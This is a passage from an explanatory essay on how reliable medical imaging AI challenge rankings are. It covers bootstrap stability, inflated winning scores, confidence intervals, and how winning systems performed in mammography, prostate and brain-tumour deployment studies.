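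$$s_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\,r\,s_A s_B}$$

Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, measured this correlation between the 19 systems that entered the Medical Segmentation Decathlon. The median was 0.67, and the middle half of the values lay between 0.44 and 0.82. The table shows how the correlation affects a lead of 0.01 when each system's scores have a standard deviation of 0.10.

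| Correlation between the systems | Spread of the differences | Chance that the order is wrong, 62 cases | Cases needed to reduce it to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 29% | about 540 |
| 0.44 | 0.11 | 23% | about 300 |
| 0.67 | 0.08 | 17% | about 180 |
| 0.82 | 0.06 | 10% | about 100 |

Readers cannot do this calculation from each system's mean and standard deviation alone, so organisers who want others to check a ranking need to publish every system's score on every case.

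### Drawing the test set again

Organisers rarely have a second test set, but they can imitate one with the bootstrap, which works as follows.

1. Write the scores of all the systems on one test case on a card, and make a card for every case.
2. Draw a card at random, record it and put it back. Repeat until there are as many draws as cases.
3. Rank the systems on the drawn cards, using the contest's own rule.
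4. Do this 1,000 times and count how often each system comes first.

Each redrawn test set repeats some cases and leaves others out, and on average it includes 63.2% of the original cases. Each draw selects a patient together with every system's score for that patient, so the method accounts for the correlation between systems.

In the earlier contest with three patients, B wins on mean Dice because A fails on the third patient. A can win in a redrawn set only if the third patient is never drawn, which happens with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%. B therefore keeps first place in about 70% of the samples.

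Maier-Hein and colleagues applied the bootstrap to the 56 segmentation tasks of 2015, ranking the systems by their mean score on one metric at a time. The winner kept first place in 21% of the tasks with the Dice coefficient, 11% with the Hausdorff distance and 9% with HD95.

This standard seems strict, since a winner that lost a small share of the 1,000 samples counted as unstable. A second count gives a better idea of how open these contests were. Under the Dice coefficient, a median of 15% of the other teams came first in at least 1% of the samples. The tasks had seven or eight non-winning systems on average, so the typical winner had roughly one rival that could have won with different patients. In some tasks, every other team could have won.

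Sometimes removing a single patient's test case changed the winner. In one task, 67% of the non-winning teams could have come first if the right test case had been removed. This sensitivity is unsurprising because half of all tasks up to 2016 had 20 or fewer test cases.

The same experiments showed that the winner changed less often when organisers combined scores using the mean instead of the median, and when they combined scores before ranking the systems. This stability is a reason to prefer those rules only if they also suit the medical purpose, because a ranking can stay the same across bootstrap samples without reflecting how well the systems perform.

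The bootstrap can only reuse patients already in the test set. If none of 20 cases shows a rare type of tumour, none of the 1,000 redrawn sets will either, and the ranking will look steadier than it is.

### What challengeR shows organisers

Wiesenfarth and colleagues built these checks into challengeR, a free program released with *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results*. Organisers supply a file of each system's score on each case, and the program produces a report. One plot gives each system a column of circles, one for every rank it reached in the bootstrap, with larger circles for more frequent ranks. Another shows Kendall's tau between the official ranking and each bootstrap ranking. A grid marks which systems are significantly better than which others, and a line chart shows how the ranks change under different ranking rules.

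Wiesenfarth and colleagues demonstrated the program on two invented contests, each with five systems and 50 cases. In the first, the best system always scored between 0.9 and 1, the next between 0.8 and 0.9, and so on. In the second, they drew all the scores from the same distribution, so the systems differed only by chance. Both contests give the same table of final ranks. In the plots, the systems in the first contest never change places, while those in the second are spread over many ranks.

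They then analysed nine of the Decathlon's tasks. In one with many test cases, the leading system came first in all 1,000 samples. Another had only ten cases, and most of the 19 systems scored almost perfectly. The fifth-placed system in that task had a 95% range from 4th to 13th. In at least 13 of the task's samples, significance tests found no differences between the systems, so all 19 shared first place.

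Organisers needed such a tool, because 27% of the journal papers on 83 earlier challenges gave only final ranks or summary scores. The program measures only how much a ranking depends on which test cases were used and which ranking rule was chosen. It cannot measure the effect of chance in training, because each team usually submits a single trained system.

### The luck of training

To measure how much chance in training affects a score, researchers have to train the same system several times. *Are We Overconfident in Models and Results* (2026) reports five runs of one method for outlining organs with few annotated scans. Between runs, the mean Dice coefficient had a standard deviation of about 0.001 on scans of the heart's left atrium and 0.003 to 0.004 on scans of the pancreas. These figures are for the network at the end of training. Teams often save a network at intervals and keep the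 version with the best score, which can make a method look steadier than it would be in ordinary use.

Training on everyday photographs produces variation of a similar size. *LUMA* (2026) reports that two runs of the same system on one widely used dataset differ by more than 1.4 percentage points of average IoU about 5% of the time. On a second dataset, they differ by more than 0.3 points equally often.

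Published scores for nnU-Net vary too. *Progressive Growing of Patch Size* (2025) collects the Dice coefficients that different papers reported for it on the same datasets and attributes the differences to variation between training runs. Some of the papers used an older version of the program, although its developers say the two versions perform equally well.

In the example, suppose that each system's mean Dice coefficient varies by 0.0037 from one training run to the next, as on the pancreas scans. The difference between the two systems then varies by about 0.005 because of training alone. On 62 cases, this raises the chance that the order is wrong only from 16% to 19%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of patients. On 620 cases, it raises the chance from 0.1% to about 5%, because testing on more patients does not average out the variation between training runs.

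Which figure applies depends on whether the reader wants to use the trained model or the method behind it. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) points out that when competition models are fixed, the test data are the only remaining source of variation. A hospital that installs the winner's container gets exactly the system that won, so the 0.1% applies. For a researcher who trains the winning method again on other scans, the 5% applies. Teams can reduce the difference by averaging several networks trained from different random starting points.

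### The best of many

The winner's score tends to be too high even if no team submits twice, as in the earlier example of 20 equally good entries. Recent tasks have had a median of 12 entries. If 12 equally good systems compete, and their scores vary and correlate as in the 62-case example, the part of each system's mean score not shared with the others has a standard error of about 0.007. The highest of 12 such values is on average 1.63 standard errors above the true level, so the winner's Dice coefficient will be about 0.012 too high on average.

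*Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) illustrates how chance can produce a high winning score, using a contest to predict 20 tosses of a fair coin. One entrant has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 right. With 1,000 independent entrants, there is an 18% chance that at least one does, and that person would appear to predict coin tosses with at least 90% accuracy.

A more realistic simulation had 1,000 systems, each with a true accuracy of 90%, tested on 3,000 cases. The best score averaged 91.7%. A new system with a true accuracy of about 91.1%, which would be a significant improvement over a single rival, had only a 10% chance of matching that score. So the luckiest of many weaker systems can keep a better one out of first place.

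When Møllersen and Holsbø let the systems differ in quality and made their errors correlate, as in real contests, the best score exceeded the true best by one percentage point instead of 1.7. They suggest that results are therefore more inflated in young fields, where teams try very different models, than in mature ones, where most teams use variants of the same model.

In a Kaggle contest on diseases of cassava leaves, 3,752 teams took part. The winner had an accuracy of 0.9132 on about 15,000 test images, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9086 to 0.9177. The second-placed team's accuracy, 0.9043, was below that interval, so the winner's lead is unlikely to be due to luck.

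The medical example is a 2020 melanoma recognition contest whose winner had an AUC of 0.949. Fewer than 2% of the 7,687 test images showed a melanoma, so the score depended on how the system ranked at most about 150 melanoma images against the rest. Møllersen and Holsbø pulled all the teams' scores toward a common value until the highest score they would expect to observe, allowing for chance, matched 0.949. This gave an estimate of 0.899 for the best true AUC.

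That correction is probably too large. Almost two thirds of the teams scored above 0.899, but no more than about half should have if 0.899 were the best true value and the teams' errors were independent. Møllersen and Holsbø acknowledge that assuming independence exaggerates the inflation. They do not dispute that the winning team deserved first place. The published AUC of 0.949 is doubtful, however, and a hospital would probably get a lower one on its own patients.

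### Doubtful wins in published papers

Christodoulou and colleagues estimated how often published claims of superiority could be due to chance in the selection of test cases. They examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, 126 on classification and 221 on segmentation. More than 80% claimed that the new method beat the existing ones, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers supported the claim with a significance test. The median gap between the best and second-best method was 0.01 in both groups. The median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation.

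The researchers had enough information for 43 classification and 131 segmentation papers to calculate the probability that the second-ranked method was really as good as the first or better. The calculation for segmentation is essentially the one in the 62-case example. The papers rarely gave the spread of the scores, and almost none gave the correlation between methods, so the researchers estimated both from other data, mainly the Decathlon.

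| | Classification papers | Segmentation papers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a false claim above 5% | 86% | 53% |
| Probability of a false claim above 30% | 58% | 25% |

The 86% is the share of papers in which the evidence left more than a one in twenty chance of a false claim, not the share of claims that are false. That chance can be at most 50%, when the two methods have the same score and either is equally likely to be better. The conclusions held when the researchers used higher or lower correlations.

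Classification papers did worse despite larger test sets because each image gives only one piece of information, right or wrong, while a Dice coefficient summarises thousands of voxels. Suppose system A correctly diagnoses 80% of 500 patients and system B 79%. If both correctly diagnose the same 67% of patients, the typical overlap in the study, then 65 patients are correctly diagnosed only by A and 60 only by B. A leads by five patients, but chance typically shifts the difference by about $\sqrt{65 + 60}$, or 11 patients. The probability that B is really as good as A or better is about one third.

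Christodoulou and colleagues calculate that, to bring the risk below 5% for a gap of 0.01, segmentation papers would need test sets about ten times as large as the median, and classification papers at least eight times as large.

These percentages come from papers in which researchers compared their own method with others, so they do not estimate how many challenge winners are doubtful. The same calculation applies to challenges because it uses only the gap, the number of cases, the spread of the scores and the correlation between systems. With 102 cases (the median in recent challenge tasks) and the spread of 0.08 from the example, there is about a 10% chance that two systems separated by 0.01 are in the wrong order.

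Challenges have some advantages over studies in which researchers test their own method. Organisers hold every system's score on every case, so they can calculate the spread of the scores and the correlation between systems' scores instead of estimating them. Researchers who test their own method may also have chosen its settings by looking at the test results. But a challenge winner has more rivals, and each has some chance of being the better system.

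### Confidence intervals and the size of the test set

A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for a system's true score. If a method for calculating 95% intervals works properly, about 95 of every 100 test sets will give an interval that contains the true score. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same MICCAI segmentation papers, found that only one of the 221 reported confidence intervals. The study reconstructed the intervals for 77 papers. The median width was 0.03, three times the typical gap between the first and second methods, and in 64.9% of the papers the second method's mean lay inside the winner's interval.

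This comparison makes the rankings look slightly less certain than they are, because an interval around one system's score doesn't account for both systems being tested on the same patients. An interval around the difference between their scores is usually narrower when the scores are strongly correlated.

André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, studied how many cases such intervals need. They used 12 segmentation and 12 classification tasks, with 19 trained models for each group of tasks. For every model and task, they fitted a smooth distribution to the real results and treated it as the true one. They drew artificial test sets of different sizes from it, 10,000 per size in most experiments, and calculated an interval from each set. They then checked how wide the intervals were and how often they contained the true value.

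The number of cases needed ranged from a few dozen to several thousand. The table gives typical values.

| Type of score | Width of the 95% interval | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation scores | 0.10 | about 50 |
| Classification scores | 0.10 | about 250 |
| Mean Dice coefficient | 0.05 | about 250 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.05 | about 1,000 |
| AUC | 0.05 | more than 1,000 |

Individual systems differed widely, and a quarter of the segmentation results needed fewer than 50 cases for a width of 0.05.

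These figures suggest that the 62-case example understates the uncertainty. An interval 0.05 wide from 250 cases implies that a system's Dice coefficient has a standard deviation of about 0.20 across patients, twice the value assumed in the example. With that spread and a correlation of 0.67, a system leading by 0.01 on 62 cases would have about a 31% chance of actually being the worse one. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 700 cases.

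Small test sets can also make the intervals unreliable. With ten cases, the bootstrap intervals for the mean Dice coefficient contained the true value only 88–89% of the time. Intervals for average boundary distances needed about three times as many cases to be similarly reliable, because a few very large errors distort the average. One popular variant of the bootstrap, the default in the software library SciPy, works well for the mean but fails badly for the median, and the failure gets worse as the test set grows. André and colleagues found that the simplest version, which takes the middle 95% of the bootstrap results, was the most dependable overall.

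All of these methods assume cases are independent, so an interval computed by treating several slices from one patient as separate cases will usually be too narrow.

### Remedies and their limits

The most direct way to make a first place more certain is to use a larger test set. This is expensive because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases, so organisers need four times as many annotated scans to halve it. Even a huge test set doesn't remove the random variation from training, which also affects comparisons between methods.

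Organisers can correct the winner's inflated score by testing the leading systems again on new cases. If the first test decides the winner and organisers report only its score on the new cases, selection does not inflate that score. If they instead use the new cases to choose among three finalists, the winner's score is somewhat inflated again, though less than when choosing among 12 systems.

Organisers can use significance tests to judge whether one system performs better than another, but they have to correct for the number of comparisons, and 12 systems form 66 pairs. Holm's procedure, which challengeR offers, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/66, the next below 0.05/65, and so on until one fails.

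Whether a lead counts as significant also depends on the test. The commonly used Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences between two systems by size and compares the total ranks in favour of each. *Medical Image Segmentation* explains that it measures how consistent a difference is across images, so a small but regular advantage can be significant while a larger, erratic one is not. If system A's Dice coefficient is 0.05 higher than B's on 50 patients and 0.50 lower on the other 10, the test finds A significantly better (p < 0.01), although B's mean is 0.04 higher. Organisers who rank by the mean should therefore test the difference in means, for example with the bootstrap.

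Maier-Hein and colleagues found tasks in which the winner was highly significantly better than the runner-up but the bootstrap ranking was very unstable, and tasks with the opposite pattern. They decided against using significance tests to compare the stability of challenges, partly because a test's result depends heavily on the number of cases.

When a test finds no significant difference between systems, organisers can give them the same rank. One method ranks systems by how many rivals each significantly beats, so systems with equal counts tie and can share first place. This avoids naming a winner because of a negligible lead. But in a contest with only ten test cases, most systems may tie for first because there is too little evidence to tell them apart, even if some are better than others.

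The groups can also overlap, which leads to the same inconsistency as near-ties. For example, A may be significantly better than C even though B does not differ significantly from either. Maier-Hein and colleagues list how to group algorithms sensibly among the open research questions.

A significant difference may also be too small to matter to patients. With the spread of 0.08 from the example, about 17,000 cases would be enough to make a lead of 0.001 significant, though no surgeon would notice it. In 2024, Christodoulou and colleagues suggested borrowing the superiority margin from clinical trials, where researchers state how large an improvement must be to count. Organisers could then compare the lead's whole confidence interval with that margin. The table uses a margin of 0.02 and the same spread.

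| Lead in mean Dice | Test cases | 95% interval for the lead | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 62 | −0.010 to 0.030 | Undecided |
| 0.01 | 620 | 0.004 to 0.016 | A is better, but by too little to matter |
| 0.03 | 620 | 0.024 to 0.036 | A is better by enough to matter |

With this margin, two systems are equivalent if the whole interval lies between −0.02 and 0.02, as in the second row. In the first row, B could be slightly better or A could be better by a useful amount, so the interval supports neither equivalence nor a win for A.

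Doctors have to help set the margin that counts as a meaningful difference between scores, because it cannot be determined from statistics alone. A difference of 0.02 in the Dice coefficient may be trivial for a liver but serious for a small tumour beside the optic nerve. Organisers should publish the margin before they see any scores.

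## What a high rank says about use outside the challenge

Even when system A's lead over system B is statistically reliable and large enough to matter to doctors, it shows only that A does better on patients like those in the test set. A hospital wants to know whether A would also do better on its own patients, and whether A is good enough to use. A ranking cannot show whether a system is good enough, because some entry comes first even when all of them are poor.

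### What a hospital needs to know

A challenge result is more likely to hold at a hospital whose patients and scanners resemble those in the test set. Few hospitals can assume such a match, because the median task in recent challenges used images from one centre.

The metric also has to reflect the decision doctors will make. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Mendrik and Aylward, 2018) discusses a program that outlines tumours slightly better than its rival. Radiotherapists also treat a margin of tissue around the tumour, and if they cannot safely shrink that margin, the patient gets the same treatment with either program.

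The share of ill patients in the test data can also change which system wins. Organisers who want enough examples of a disease may include a far higher share of ill patients than a doctor would normally see. For example, they might test two systems on patients half of whom are ill, while a screening clinic would use them on a population in which 1% are ill.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
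| Ill patients identified | 95% | 80% |
| Healthy patients cleared | 80% | 90% |
| Accuracy when half the patients are ill | 87.5% | 85% |
| Accuracy when 1% are ill | 80.2% | 89.9% |
| False alarms per 1,000 patients when 1% are ill | 198 | 99 |

System A wins the challenge, but system B is more accurate in the clinic and raises half as many false alarms. Ranking by AUC avoids this reversal because AUC does not depend on the proportion of patients who are ill. But a reader cannot work out from the AUC alone how many healthy people the clinic would call back.

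### Insight challenges and deployment challenges

Mendrik and Aylward argue that organisers should decide at the start which kind of question they are asking. They expand the idea in a longer paper, *A Framework for Challenge Design* (2021), which distinguishes two types of challenge.

An insight challenge is meant to show which kinds of method suit a task and what makes them fail, so its organisers can use a small set of deliberately chosen cases. They might collect only scans with severe disease, or scans from as many machines as possible. The leaderboard is then a rough estimate, and most of the value comes from studying the results afterwards. For example, thirty scans of unusual tumours could show that every system misses tumours near the skull, but not how often a system would miss a tumour in an ordinary clinic.

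A deployment challenge tests whether any entry solves a stated medical problem. The organisers have to define the target patients, draw a large random sample of them, and agree with doctors on the reference and on metrics that show when a system is good enough. They also keep a separate hold-out set to test whether an entry reaches the required level.

Mendrik and Aylward consider most medical challenges so far to be insight challenges, because organisers usually started from images they already had. Collecting more images does not by itself turn an insight challenge into a deployment challenge. In a simulation, they trained simple programs to tell two groups of patients apart by a single measurement. With clean training data, 200 cases were enough to detect a difference of 0.04 between two programs. When 2% of the training cases had the wrong label, it took about 500.

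One proposal is for companies to run deployment challenges as part of clinical trials, for which they already recruit suitable patients. Few companies have done so, perhaps because they would have to let rivals test their systems on data they had paid for.

### The organisers' verdicts

Eisenmann and colleagues' survey of the 2021 competitions also asked organisers what their contests had achieved. Of the 54 who responded, 47% reported substantial progress and 32% minor progress. They said 43% of the winners had exceeded the state of the art, but considered only 11% of the problems, or about six, solved. Organisers have some reason to overstate what their own contests achieved, so the true share of solved problems may be even lower.

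They most often blamed failures on particular imaging conditions such as blur (27%), on poor generalisation to new data (23%) and on categories that systems handled especially badly (19%). Rare diseases often fall into such categories.

One contest imitated ordinary use by testing the models at 21 institutions, and they failed at three. An average score can hide such failures. Suppose one system has a Dice coefficient of 0.90 at 18 hospitals and 0.40 at the other three, while a rival scores 0.80 at all 21. The first system ranks higher, with an average of 0.83 against 0.80, even though it performs poorly at three hospitals. Organisers can expose the problem by publishing each system's score at each hospital.

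### Mammograms: a winner behind the radiologists

The Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge of 2016 and 2017 came close to a deployment challenge. Entrants had to estimate whether a woman would be diagnosed with breast cancer within a year, as Schaffter, Buist and colleagues describe in *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* (2020). The main dataset held 144,231 screening examinations of 85,580 women from a health system in Washington state. Of these women, 1.1% had cancer, and biopsies confirmed each case, so the reference labels did not depend on anyone's reading of the image. Teams submitted programs and never saw the test images.

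Of 126 teams, 31 reached the final test. The best entry had an AUC of 0.858. To compare it with the radiologists, the organisers set its threshold so that it caught the same share of cancers as they did, 85.9%, and compared how many healthy women each would have called back. The last column gives the results per 1,000 women screened.

| Reader | Healthy women cleared | Healthy women called back per 1,000 screened |
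|---|---|---|
| Best single entry | 66.3% | 333 |
| Eight leading entries combined | 76.1% | 236 |
| Radiologists | 90.5% | 94 |
| Eight entries combined with the radiologist's verdict | 92.0% | 79 |

The contest's best system would have called back more than three times as many healthy women as the radiologists without finding more cancers. The leaderboard could not show this because it compared the entries only with one another. The systems date from 2017, and later ones have done better against doctors.

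The organisers then ran the top 20 entries on 166,578 examinations from Sweden, which nobody had used for training. The same entry came first, and the two rankings by AUC had a correlation of 0.98. This is the best evidence among these contests that a ranking can hold in another country. However, the entries varied widely in quality, with a median AUC of 0.611 in the main part of the contest, and the order would probably be less stable among closely matched entries.

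The winner's AUC rose to 0.903 on Swedish mammograms, perhaps because women in Sweden go longer between screenings, which may make cancers easier to detect. The benefit of adding the programs also depended on how many radiologists read each mammogram. Combining the eight entries with one Swedish radiologist's verdict raised the share of healthy women cleared from 96.7% to 98.5%. But Swedish clinics have two radiologists read each mammogram, and the pair already cleared 98.5%. Adding the programs to the pair's verdict gave no improvement, at 98.1%.

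Schaffter and colleagues estimate that the combination could spare more than half a million American women a year an unnecessary follow-up. They calculated the combined results afterwards, without showing the programs' output to any radiologist, so the estimate assumes that radiologists using the system would do as well as the formula.

The winning network came from the French company Therapixel, and Reinke and colleagues trace the company's product MammoScreen to this contest. US regulators cleared the later product, not the 2017 entry. First place was a reasonable sign that the team could build a good system, but not that its entry was ready to use. The ranking also changed after the deadline, when the best teams kept working with additional training data and another entry overtook the leading ones.

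### Prostate biopsies: the same programs in other laboratories

The 1,010 teams in the PANDA contest of 2020 trained their grading programs on biopsies from one Dutch and one Swedish centre. The organisers later chose 15 of the top 30 teams and ran their programs on slides that other laboratories had prepared and scanned. *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer* gives the results. The agreement figures in the table are averages over these programs, measured by a form of kappa that penalises larger grading errors more heavily. The other two rows describe one typical program.

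| | Same centres as the training data | American laboratories | Another Swedish hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsies | 545 | 741 | 330 |
| Agreement with specialists (kappa) | 0.931 | 0.862 | 0.868 |
| Biopsies with cancer identified | 99.7% | 98.6% | 97.7% |
| Healthy biopsies cleared | 92.9% | 75.2% | 84.3% |

The programs still found nearly all the cancers, but in America the typical program classified a quarter of the healthy biopsies as cancerous, compared with 7% at the original centres. The organisers think this happened partly because teams had set the programs' thresholds using European slides. Slides from a new laboratory look slightly different, which can put many healthy biopsies above the threshold. A laboratory could correct much of this by resetting the threshold on a sample of its own slides.

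Whether the programs matched the pathologists depends on the measure. On 237 of the American cases, 20 general pathologists agreed with the specialists about as well as the programs did (0.820 against 0.828). The programs missed fewer cancers on average, 1.9% against 7.3%, but the typical program correctly identified only 75% of the healthy biopsies as cancer-free, compared with 95% for the typical pathologist. A laboratory might accept more false alarms in return for fewer missed cancers if a pathologist checks the biopsies afterward, but not if it wants a final diagnosis from the program.

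The study used stored slides and single biopsies, whereas pathologists normally examine several biopsies from each patient. The organisers concluded that the results justified trials in clinical practice, which is a weaker claim than saying the systems were ready for use.

### Prostate MRI: which doctors to compare with

The PI-CAI contest concerned an earlier step, finding significant prostate cancer on MRI scans. Its organisers registered the protocol publicly, according to *Evaluating Biparametric Versus Multiparametric Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, a related study of the same radiologists' readings. An international consortium trained the system on 9,207 examinations, all Dutch, and tested it on 1,000 others from the Netherlands and Norway.

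For the main comparison, 62 radiologists from 20 countries read 400 of the test cases. The system had an AUC of 0.91 and the radiologists averaged 0.86. When the organisers set the system to catch 89.4% of cancers, the same share as the radiologists, it raised half as many false alarms as they did.

The radiologists in that comparison read the scans without the information they would normally have, so the organisers also compared the system with the original readings of all 1,000 cases, made by doctors who knew the patients' histories and could consult colleagues. This time the system had no advantage. At the same sensitivity of 96.1%, it cleared 68.9% of patients without significant cancer and the doctors cleared 69.0%.

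The organisers asked whether the system was at most 0.05 worse than the doctors. The lower end of the confidence interval was −0.04, which meets that condition, but they wrote in their published summary that the study did not confirm it. *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics* (2025), a review, interprets the results as support for using such a system to sort cases or act as a second reader, but not to replace radiologists.

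Comparing a system with doctors still does not show how using it affects their work. Researchers can measure this by having the same people read scans with and without its help, but that takes far more work than scoring a leaderboard. In *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (2025), 61 readers from 53 centres each read 60 examinations both with and without AI assistance, over almost four months.

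*Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (2026), a smaller study of a commercial system, found no improvement in readers' accuracy or in their agreement with one another. Six readers assessed 100 patients, and their AUC was 0.87 with the system and 0.86 without it. Trainees changed their scores more often than experts did. The system did not come from a contest, and 100 patients are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Still, a program's high score when tested alone does not guarantee that its users will improve.

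Another commercial system was trained partly on PROSTATEx, a public dataset from an earlier challenge. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* (2025) reports a test of this system on 252 patients at six British sites, where its AUC was 0.91 and the radiologists' was 0.95. The researchers judged the system non-inferior because they had set a margin of 10%. PI-CAI's margin was half as wide, and a gap of 0.04 measured on 252 patients would probably not have met it.

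### Brain tumours at 32 institutions

The Federated Tumor Segmentation challenge (FeTS) was a response to doubts about the value of winning a challenge. *OpenFL* (2022), which describes software for training models across hospitals, explains that it is often unclear how well even winning algorithms perform on real clinical data, because challenge images usually come from a few institutions under controlled conditions.

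In one of its tasks, the FeTS challenge sent segmentation programs to hospitals so that the scans could stay there. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2022 edition, which covered 32 institutions. Eight had already contributed to the test set of the BraTS challenge, and the other 24 were new. The organisers tested five new entries and 36 models from the 2021 edition of BraTS, on more than four times as many cases as BraTS had used.

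The models worked well on average and at many hospitals, but worse at others. Even the top-ranked model failed on some patients. Zenk and colleagues conclude that current algorithms may not be robust enough for widespread use unless each institution adapts them. Their study is stronger evidence than the PANDA re-test of how well a model will work at a new hospital, because it covers many more sites. It also shows how much a contest can miss when its test images come from only a few sites.

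### Whether leaderboards find useful methods

The 2021 survey gives some support to critics who say that leaderboards steer researchers toward whatever is easy to score. Winners advised designing methods around the contest's metrics, but some organisers said those metrics did not reflect the medical need. In some contests, entrants had substantially improved the labelling of individual pixels but made little progress on whole patients or lesions. Eisenmann and colleagues infer that researchers largely overfit to the current metrics instead of solving the medical problem.

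Defenders of challenges can point to methods that contests brought to notice. Mendrik and Aylward credit a registration contest with showing the value of mutual information, which aligns two scans by measuring how well the brightness of one predicts the brightness of the other. They also cite the CAMELYON contest, in which programs found cancer in lymph nodes better than 11 pathologists did, though the pathologists had limited time. nnU-Net also came out of contests. According to *Validation of open-source deep learning segmentation tools for automated glioma volumetry* (2026), so did the three segmentation models in the FeTS software, which anyone can download and use.

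These successes were selected from hundreds of contests, and a fair test would follow every winner and count how many proved useful. Researchers might also have adopted the same methods without a contest. But nnU-Net's record is hard to dismiss, because the method has done well across many organs, types of scan and sets of contest rules. Repeatedly finishing near the top under different conditions is evidence of generalisation that a single first place does not provide.

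PANDA suggests that the critics are partly right. The contest ran for about three months, and one team reached an agreement of 0.90 with the specialists within the first ten days. Teams submitted more than 34,000 versions in all, many of them after the programs had reached a high standard. The leaderboard used only European slides, so none of these submissions could reveal the false alarms in American laboratories, and teams had no way to work on the problem that would matter most to a new user.

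A hospital can look for such failures itself if the entrants have released their programs. With 100 healthy biopsies, the measured share that a program clears typically varies by about four percentage points by chance, so a fall from 93% to 75% would be obvious. Checking for missed cancers in a screening programme is much harder, because at the 1.1% cancer rate in the mammography contest, a clinic would have to screen about 9,000 women to include 100 with cancer.
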